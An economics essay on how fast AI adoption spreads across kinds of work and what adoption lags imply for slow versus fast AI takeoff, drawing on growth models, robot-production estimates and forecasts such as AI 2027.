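In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes moving Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another in 11 days. Bun had roughly 535,000 lines of code, and he was the only engineer supervising Claude. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, as more than 800,000 lines of new code. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that one engineer did most of the work with a team's support. The AI cost about $120,000, and the engineer estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or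 two.

Both projects come from companies that sell AI programming tools, and companies rarely publicise the rewrites they abandon. Rewriting also suits AI unusually well, because the old program shows what the new one has to do, and engineers can run both and compare the results. A company that wants to change how it handles customers has no such reference to check against. Still, the rewrites are strong evidence that AI can do some complementary work itself, many times faster than people could, unlike any earlier technology in the historical studies.

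### What nobody has written down

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of the knowledge in an organisation is tacit, meaning that nobody has recorded it. A clerk may know which supplier always delivers late and which customer needs a phone call before a price rise. AI has to learn this knowledge separately in each company, and companies may refuse to share it with an AI developer.

Patel, who considers diffusion a weak excuse, agrees that this obstacle is real. He can hire a video editor who learns his tastes over six months, but he has found no comparable way to teach a model. Amodei replied that programmers rarely complain about this, because a model can learn a lot from what it reads in a single session. Patel answered that programming is a special case, because most of what a new programmer needs to know is in the code.

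The most important open question about the delay seems to be whether AI can pick up unwritten knowledge by watching and asking, as a new employee does. If it can, firms will need to prepare much less; otherwise, every office will have to document its work first. Amodei gave even odds that AI would match an experienced video editor within one to three years.

Some changes need other people's consent, however capable the AI is. A hospital can't change its billing unless insurers agree, and a manufacturer can't make its suppliers adopt a new ordering system. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that even artificial general intelligence does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

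### Licences and liability

The law can keep people from using an AI that already works. The clearest example in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) is debt collection. More than 70 percent of Americans sued by debt collectors lose because they never respond, although responding is not complicated. New York's form is mostly checkboxes, but people have to decide whether to invoke "laches", a legal doctrine few of them have heard of.

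The non-profit Upsolve trained volunteers to explain the form. It then had to go to court, because New York allows only licensed lawyers to give legal advice. A federal judge protected the volunteers, but an appeals court overturned the decision. A chatbot could explain the form to everyone at almost no cost, but its developer would run the same legal risk. LegalZoom, which automates routine legal documents, faced lawsuits of this kind in 2011, 2015, 2017 and 2024.

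Regulators can also remove such barriers. The International Bar Association's *The AI-native law firm* reports that in May 2025 the regulator for solicitors in England and Wales approved Garfield.Law, a firm that delivers its services entirely through AI. The approval came 18 months before the release of today's best models.

Liability for mistakes can slow adoption even where AI isn't banned. A doctor who follows bad advice from an AI can still face a malpractice claim. In surveys by the American Medical Association, a majority of doctors were using AI by 2024, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12 percent used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before. Models are far better now than they were then, but liability depends on what courts and insurers accept as well as on accuracy.

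Self-driving cars show that approval can take a long time but is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor note that development took more than two decades, because companies could not safely learn from mistakes on public roads. By the end of 2025, Waymo's cars had driven more than 170 million miles with no one at the wheel (Tsui 2026, in *ML at Waymo*).

In some services, AI could spread quickly and still produce little benefit. Curl and colleagues describe lawsuits as a contest in which each side needs to do better work than the other. If one side uses AI to file twice as many motions, the other has to use it to answer them, and a human judge has to read them all. Similarly, when documents became digital, they got easier to search, but lawyers demanded and handed over many more of them. By one estimate from defence lawyers, the two sides exchanged over a thousand pages for every page that reached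 a trial. A survey could therefore find that law firms were adopting AI rapidly even if their clients were paying as much as before.

Public opinion will affect how soon governments change the rules. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, thinks that society resists change more than it did in earlier technological revolutions, and that AI has given most people few visible new goods. Voters who have gained little may see no reason to loosen the rules.

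### Old investments and new habits

Existing equipment is less of a reason to delay adopting AI than it was to delay adopting steam. A miller who switched to steam had to abandon a water wheel he had paid for, while a company that replaces office work with AI mostly stops paying wages and has less equipment to write off. The sunk investment is largely the years that employees spent learning their skills. They therefore have good reason to resist, and managers often depend on them to judge whether the AI works, as football manufacturers in Sialkot depended on their cutters.

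New firms can avoid this conflict by using AI from the start. AI's low fixed costs should help it spread quickly among these firms, as in Hornbeck and colleagues' simulations. A new two-person accounting firm could use AI for most of its work without having to reorganise staff, though it would still need clients who trusted it.

Learning to use AI should also take less time than learning to use most machines. A Ghanaian farmer needed about a year to test one amount of fertiliser on pineapples, whereas an insurer can give AI last year's claims and compare its decisions with the real ones within a week. The AI can also explain how it should be used, and one company's improved instructions can work for thousands of others.

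People can still misjudge how much AI helps them. Patel reminded Amodei of a study in which experienced programmers believed AI had made them faster, although it had made them about 20 percent slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, so that figure can't be used to judge their present value. But the study is a good reason to measure output rather than rely only on what users report.

### Financing moves to the builders

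Someone has to pay for data centres before customers can rent AI work. This has moved the financing problem from the many firms that use AI to the few that build the data centres. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to The Next Web, which cited a count by Bloomberg. The total includes energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. Fortune reported that the first four of these companies planned capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. Anthropic has disclosed about $895 billion of commitments, equal to 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

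Data centre builders are betting on how fast customers will adopt AI. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, lasts five years and has to earn a 10 percent annual return. It needs about $2.6 billion of revenue each year, before running costs. If customers arrive one year late, the builder loses the first year's revenue, which has a present value of about $2.4 billion, nearly a quarter of the investment.

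Amodei described the same risk at Anthropic. A data centre takes a year or two to build, so he had to decide early in 2026 how much computing capacity to buy for 2027. He said that if he bought enough for $1 trillion of yearly revenue and only $800 billion came in, the company would go bankrupt. He therefore bought less, even though Anthropic might then be unable to serve all its customers.

The users' financing problem can return in the form of higher prices. If builders invest too little, computing will be scarce and too expensive for all but the most valuable uses. If they invest too much and some fail, lenders may refuse to finance the next round. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, expects more than $10 trillion of investment in AI by the end of the decade and asks whether so much borrowing could raise interest rates. Higher rates would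 make it more expensive for other firms to buy robots or rebuild their factories.

### Four kinds of work

The delay will probably vary widely between kinds of work. The table assumes that highly capable AI is available for much less than human work costs and that governments add no new restrictions. Each range is a rough guess at the 10–90 lag, based on past lags and the causes of delay that remain. The lag is measured by the amount of work AI does, not by the number of firms using it.

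| Kind of work | Examples | 10–90 lag (years) | Main cause of delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-contained digital tasks | Translating a manual, rewriting a program | 1–4 | Security checks and approval |
| Linked office processes | Purchasing, insurance claims | 4–10 | Unwritten knowledge and other people's consent |
| Regulated services | Diagnosis, legal advice | 5–20 | Licences and liability |
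| Physical production | Construction, factory assembly | 10–25 | Making and installing equipment |

Firms will probably automate self-contained tasks first because they can test AI on them cheaply and change little else. Hybrid corn spread in as little as four years in the fastest states, even though each trial took a whole season. If firms still did most of these tasks by hand five years after AI could do them reliably, Patel and Amodei would both have been badly wrong.

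The lag in automating linked office processes depends mainly on whether AI can learn on the job. AT&T needed two to three years to prepare each telephone exchange, and a large company has many processes to change and a limited number of managers to do it. AI that could learn a firm's unwritten rules and rebuild its software overnight might reduce the lag to four years. If employees had to teach it everything, the lag might exceed ten years.

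In regulated services, adoption may rise quickly in particular places even if the national or global average rises slowly. Each jurisdiction will start when its own rules allow, much as hybrid corn began to spread in each state only after companies had bred a variety suited to it. The range also leaves out the wait before adoption reaches 10 percent, which a legal ban could extend indefinitely.

Of the causes of delay, physical production is the hardest for highly capable AI to shorten. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Ege Erdil expects AI-controlled robots to do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed in 2027, but his median date for full automation is 2040. Factories now install about 600,000 industrial robots a year. If AI made robots useful for 50 million jobs, and production doubled every two years, manufacturers would still need about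 ten years to supply one robot per job.

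## What adoption lags imply for slow and fast takeoff

The same AI would produce very different economies with a 10–90 lag of two years and one of 20. As an illustration, suppose AI multiplies output by G once everyone has fully adopted it, and each adopter adds the same amount. If output without AI is 1 and a share p of users have adopted, output is

Y = 1 + (G − 1)p

When p follows a logistic curve with speed b, output grows at the rate

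g = b(G − 1) · p(1 − p)/[1 + (G − 1)p]

Output grows fastest before half the users have adopted, because each adds the same amount to a growing total. Setting the derivative of g to zero gives

(G − 1)p² + 2p − 1 = 0

so growth peaks at p = 1/(√G + 1), which is 24 percent adoption when G is 10. Putting this back into the equation for g gives

peak growth = b(√G − 1)/(√G + 1)

| AI multiplies output by | Peak growth, 15-year lag | 10-year lag | 5-year lag |
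| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5% a year | 8% | 15% |
| 10 | 15% | 23% | 46% |
| 100 | 24% | 36% | 72% |

These rates compound continuously, so output doubles in a year at ln 2, or 69 percent.

The fraction in the formula is always less than 1, so growth can't exceed b however productive AI is. For output to double in a year, b must be above ln 2, which means the 10–90 lag must be less than about 6.3 years. If AI multiplies output by 10, the lag must be less than about 3.2 years for output to double that fast. With a 15-year lag, even a tenfold gain wouldn't produce the four-year doubling in Christiano's definition of slow takeoff.

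### If AI keeps improving

The formula describes a single improvement that spreads and then stops. Suppose instead that potential output, meaning what the economy could produce if everyone used the best AI available, grows at a constant rate r. If firms always run L years behind, actual output is

Y(t) = e^(r(t − L))

which also grows at rate r. With potential growing by 30 percent a year and a lag of five years, output would be only 27 percent of its potential, but it would still grow by 30 percent a year. The lag postpones the acceleration by five years without making it any weaker.

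Both calculations keep the speed of adoption fixed, although AI can already rebuild some of the software that slows adoption. They also leave out the tendency of those with the most to gain to adopt first. They treat AI workers and robots as available on demand, when someone has to build them, and they count work done by AI as adding to output even if other work can't keep up. Economists' disagreements about AI and growth are mostly about these last two assumptions.

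### The case for slow growth

The economist Tyler Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, guessed that AI would add half a percentage point a year to economic growth. After 30 years, output would be about 16 percent higher than otherwise. He accepts optimistic views of the technology itself but expects a slow take-off because much of the economy consists of government, universities and other sectors that change slowly. As the products of efficient industries get cheaper, these slow sectors take a larger share of spending, so they hold back average growth more.

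Cowen adds that people become more of a bottleneck as AI improves. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, patients would gain little until regulators could approve drugs faster. In some work the weakest contributor determines the quality of the whole, and in a team of people and AIs the weakest contributor will soon be a person. He also points out that American growth has usually stayed close to 2 percent a year, even as electricity and computers spread.

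That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because none of those technologies could replace people at most of their work. The bottleneck argument is better, but the figure of half a point doesn't follow from it, and Cowen calls that figure very much a guess. American productivity growth in 2026 is consistent with both his view and the early part of a steep S-curve.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give the bottleneck argument a mathematical form. In their model, output requires many tasks, and the scarcest ones hold back the rest. The elasticity of substitution σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, and they set it at 0.3, which is low. Suppose the tasks that account for a share s of all costs become free and unlimited, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

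[1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti estimate that work done at a computer accounts for about a third of GDP. Unlimited free AI for all of it would raise output by about 19 percent (the paper gives 18). With that gain (G = 1.19), peak growth from adoption would be 1.3 percent a year with a 15-year lag and 3.8 percent with a five-year lag. If Jones and Tonetti are right about G, even very fast adoption would not cause explosive growth.

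Data on computers give the model some support. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet computers' share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 percent, as one would expect if computing is a poor substitute for other inputs.

But the calculation assumes that the office workers whose tasks AI takes over do nothing else. Many of them could become nurses or electricians. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) makes a similar calculation in which people and equipment move to the tasks that remain. This reallocation multiplies the result by a further 1/(1 − s).

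| Share of costs automated | σ | Output if freed workers and equipment stay idle | Output if they move to other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One third | 0.3 | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| One third | 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| Nine tenths | 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| Nine tenths | 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |

The last column is an upper limit because it treats every worker and machine as equally useful in any job. Retraining workers also takes time, which adds another lag between what AI can do and what the economy produces. Still, the gap between the columns shows that weak links are a much smaller obstacle when workers can move to them.

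Jones and Tonetti also simulate economic growth when AI helps produce the ideas that make further automation possible. If automation continues at its historical pace across American business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would have been with constant growth. If every industry improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

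These dates depend on how quickly firms automated tasks in the past, which nobody has measured directly. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate the rate, and call this a "heroic measurement". If the true rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, their lower bound on how much faster machines improve than people do falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. By May, Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, had a revised simulation in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in the faster case.

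Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts at least 30 percent by then, because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones is willing to consider. Speed also matters in a theoretical model by Davidson and colleagues, cited in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), where growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The simulations' results depend on how fast automation proceeds, so they can't show that AI will spread slowly.

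### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30 percent in a year, and they put the chance of widespread automation followed by such growth this century at about even. Their main argument is that AI would let an economy manufacture its own workers. Today, extra machines are of limited use without more people to run them. If AI can replace people, extra output can be invested in more machines, AI workers and research, which raise output again.

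Whether growth then speeds up depends on how much additional research improves technology and how much output rises when the stock of machines and AI workers doubles. Erdil and Besiroglu use estimates in which research has strongly diminishing returns, and calculate that growth accelerates as long as the doubling raises output by more than about 60 percent. Output could rise by less than that if land, energy or something else that investment can't easily increase ran short.

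They also show that growth could be explosive without any new technology. If an AI that does one person's work costs c dollars and the economy invests a share s of its output, growth exceeds 30 percent a year when

c < $150,000 × s^(10/7)

Erdil and Besiroglu put c at about $15,000, based on chip prices in 2023 and a rough estimate of how much computing a human brain does. The economy would then need to invest 20 percent of its output. But if the brain does ten times as much computing, c is $150,000 and the economy would have to invest all of its output. The estimate of c also leaves out robots, which most physical work would need.

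In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, delays of even a few years in building the machines reduce growth only slightly. A long wait between automating the easiest and the hardest tasks would matter more. If output rose 10,000-fold over 80 years, average growth would be about 12 percent a year. For growth to average 30 percent, the same rise would have to happen in 35 years or less. Erdil and Besiroglu think automation is unlikely to take longer than 30 to 40 years, and at that pace average growth would be close to their 30 percent threshold. However, they expect growth to be uneven and fastest at the end, when the last bottlenecks disappear.

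### How fast robots could multiply

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) consider what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoids and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025, and that humanoid production was doubling every six months and arm production about every eight years. They distrust the humanoid trend because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity.

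New factories would take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts would be precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current production of suitable reducers would supply about 500,000 humanoid robots a year if every one were used for that purpose. Wartime production suggests that such limits can be overcome quickly. American tank output was growing 2.6-fold a year before the wartime surge in demand and 4.5-fold a year afterwards.

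Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Those numbers are small compared with the billions of people who do physical work. Building a billion robots would take a century at a constant 10 million a year, or about seven years if production doubled every year from that level. They assume that people run the factories, and they mostly set aside the possibility of robots building robots, which could make growth faster later.

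*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) focuses on that possibility. Binder used US government tables showing what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate the fastest an economy could grow if it made its own robot workers. Physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction time included. If the economy reinvested half its output and people consumed the rest, it would double every 20 months.

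Binder argues that slow diffusion would delay this expansion without stopping it, which matches the constant-lag calculation. Investors can also build new automated factories without waiting for existing firms to change. Even so, if the rest of the economy stays the same size, a sector that doubles every year takes 6.3 years to grow from 10 to 90 percent of output. A sector that doubles every 20 months, the fast end of the range suggested earlier for physical production, takes 10.6 years.

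The yearly doubling is an upper limit for 2017 production methods, and it assumes that AI can run every step from mining to assembly. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it until production had grown 20-fold. He expects the first doubling of total output to take several years, because there are few robots today and the machine tools for making more are scarce. Binder measures physical goods, whose prices would collapse as they became abundant, so GDP could grow much more slowly than the number of factories.

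### AI research needs few adopters

A capability takeoff could begin without any of this construction. AI developers can use a model before it goes on sale, their staff know its weaknesses, and no outside regulator has to license it to write code. A few companies could automate much of AI research while most of the economy had barely changed.

The leading AI companies have already automated much of their programming. According to Binder, their researchers had largely stopped writing their own code by August 2026. Jones's slides report that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, did better than any person on Anthropic's two-hour programming exam. But the share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how much of the research it does. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites an account by Mechanize, which makes training tasks for AI, of an engineer spending about a week on each task to fix a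 single weakness in a leading model.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a research project takes 100 days: 40 writing code, 40 waiting for experiments to run, and 20 deciding what to try and interpreting the results. AI that writes code ten times as fast cuts the total to 64 days. AI that does all the coding and thinking instantly cuts it to 40, so research goes 2.5 times as fast. Any further gain requires more chips or more efficient experiments. Many AI researchers could watch every experiment and stop the unpromising ones early. If that halved the waiting time, the project would take 20 days.

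Computing power also limits how fast developers can train larger models. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures progress in "effective compute", which combines the computing used to train a model with software efficiency. Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20 percent of them. In a simple version of the model, human effort alone raises effective compute about fivefold a year at first, then about 2.5-fold a year once developers can no longer take a larger share of the world's AI chips.

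| Version of Davidson's model | Years from 20 to 100 percent of cognitive tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Simple model, human effort alone | 8 |
| Detailed model, human effort alone | 12 |
| Detailed model, with AI speeding up research and the economy | 5 |
| Median when the inputs are uncertain | 3 |

The second and third rows suggest how much adoption matters for capability. If nobody used AI for anything, takeoff would take 12 years instead of five. Slow adoption outside the AI industry should add less than seven years, because developers would still use AI to improve their software. But it could delay takeoff by leaving less money for chips and slowing other companies' work on improving them.

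Davidson's model ignores the lag between developing and deploying AI. It also counts a task as one AI could "readily" automate if firms that made it a priority could profitably make the necessary changes within a year. Davidson widened the range by judgment to allow for such omissions, but still expected AI to go from matching human professionals to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at essentially all cognitive tasks, in less than a year. The experiments in the research example are a reason to doubt that expectation, because ten times as many researchers don't make an experiment run ten times as fast.

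Davidson's forecast is gradual in the sense that AI passes through every level of capability. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the side of Mount Everest, which is also continuous but very steep.

### *AI 2027* and its updates

The scenario *AI 2027* describes a capability takeoff driven almost entirely by research inside one company. In the scenario, AI surpasses the best programmers, then the best AI researchers, and then reaches superintelligence, all within months of one another in 2027. Each system speeds up the work on the next, so the takeoff doesn't depend on most firms adopting AI first.

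As of December 2026, the year in the title has not begun, so its central prediction remains untested. The project behind it keeps revising its forecasts, and in mid-2026 the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* moved them slightly earlier. One milestone it forecasts is an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. The original model based its forecast of this milestone on the length of programming tasks that AI could complete. The update also considers how much AI speeds up work and how much revenue it earns.

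Revenue is an unreliable measure of AI capability when adoption is slow. It can keep rising after AI stops improving, as more firms buy the existing models, and it can understate what a new model could do. The speed of research inside AI companies is more direct evidence of capability.

### Does progress itself need wide use?

Reed argues that research inside a data centre can't produce superintelligence in most fields, because AI gets good at what it can practise. The internet has vast amounts of code, which is what programmers produce, but for most other jobs it has only descriptions and advice. A model trained on these may write well about running a company without being able to run one. He thinks simulations don't solve this, because the AI can't check them against how real customers, voters or opponents would behave.

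If Reed is right, slow diffusion slows growth in capability as well as in output. Narayanan and Kapoor hold a similar view. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* illustrates this with AlphaZero, which learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself, and Waymo's cars, which had to learn on real roads. A system that needs 20 rounds of improvement will take 20 weeks if each round takes a week in a laboratory, and 20 years if each takes a year in the field.

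Recent progress fits this argument fairly well. AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many of the answers. Even in programming, Reed notes, maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automated graders accept on one well-known test. Patel's complaint that a model can solve famous mathematical problems but can't edit his videos also fits the argument.

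But the evidence that developers need practice is stronger than the evidence that they need wide adoption. Waymo learned from its own cars in a few cities while nearly everyone else kept driving themselves. An AI developer could similarly get practice in accountancy by working with a few dozen firms or buying one. About half of American employees already use AI at work at least occasionally, which gives developers a lot of feedback when customers agree to share it. Feedback will be scarcest in jobs where AI is still rarely used or the records are private.

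AI research is also among the fields least affected by this shortage, because developers can run the experiments themselves. It could therefore speed up while AI's skill at managing hospitals or negotiating contracts improved slowly. Reed replies that an AI can't design a better way of learning new jobs without a wide range of jobs to test it on. AI that learned a job within days of starting it, as some people can, would be strong evidence against him. Until such AI exists, slow diffusion probably limits the range of things AI can do more than it limits the speed of AI research.

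### Would the economy give warning?

Christiano expected people to see a takeoff coming, because weaker AI would transform the economy first. For that to happen, AI must improve gradually, and people must put each version to use before a far better one arrives. Yudkowsky doubted that they would. Erdil and Besiroglu list him among those who thought regulation could keep AI from raising growth.

The adoption formula shows how slow diffusion could hide even a gradual capability takeoff. Suppose the takeoff lasts three years, and at its start AI does 1 percent of the work it will eventually do. With a 15-year lag, AI does 2.4 percent of that work by the end of the takeoff.

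| 10–90 lag | Share of eventual work AI does after three years | Three-year rise in output if AI could eventually double it | Three-year rise in output if AI could eventually multiply it by 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 years | 2.4% | 1% | 11% |
| 5 years | 12.4% | 11% | 94% |

An increase of 1 percent over three years would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in growth. An increase of 11 percent, or about 3.6 percent a year, would raise annual growth from its ordinary 3 percent to between 6 and 7 percent. People would notice that, but it is not far above the 5 percent that Yudkowsky expected. Output doubles within four years, as Christiano's definition requires, only in the last case. A 15-year lag would therefore bring the economy closer to Yudkowsky's forecast even if Christiano were right that AI improves smoothly.

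AI companies' revenue and investment can give earlier warning than GDP. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year while AI's effect on national productivity remained hard to detect, and a handful of companies have committed trillions of dollars to data centres. Christiano's argument works better for these signs than for GDP, because they appear as soon as a few customers and investors respond. Unemployment and national output are among the slowest indicators a government could wait for.

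### How much time to adapt

If AI stopped improving, a long adoption lag would give society more time to adapt. Workers could retrain, courts could settle who is liable for mistakes, and schools could change what they teach before most employers had reorganised.

If AI keeps improving while adoption lags, unused capability builds up. Adoption may then be fast once an obstacle goes away, as it was with the mechanical cotton picker in the American Southeast. A profession that kept AI out until 2035 might go from little use to almost complete use in a few years, with a far more capable system than the one it first refused. Its members would have had longer to prepare, but they would have less experience working with AI.

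Slow adoption also does little to delay misuse. Jones argues that weak links slow growth because raising output requires improving nearly every link in a chain, but that breaking just one link can do great damage, for instance if someone hacks the financial system or a virology laboratory. A hospital may need years to reorganise its work around AI, but a criminal can use AI to attack the hospital's computers as soon as a capable model is available.
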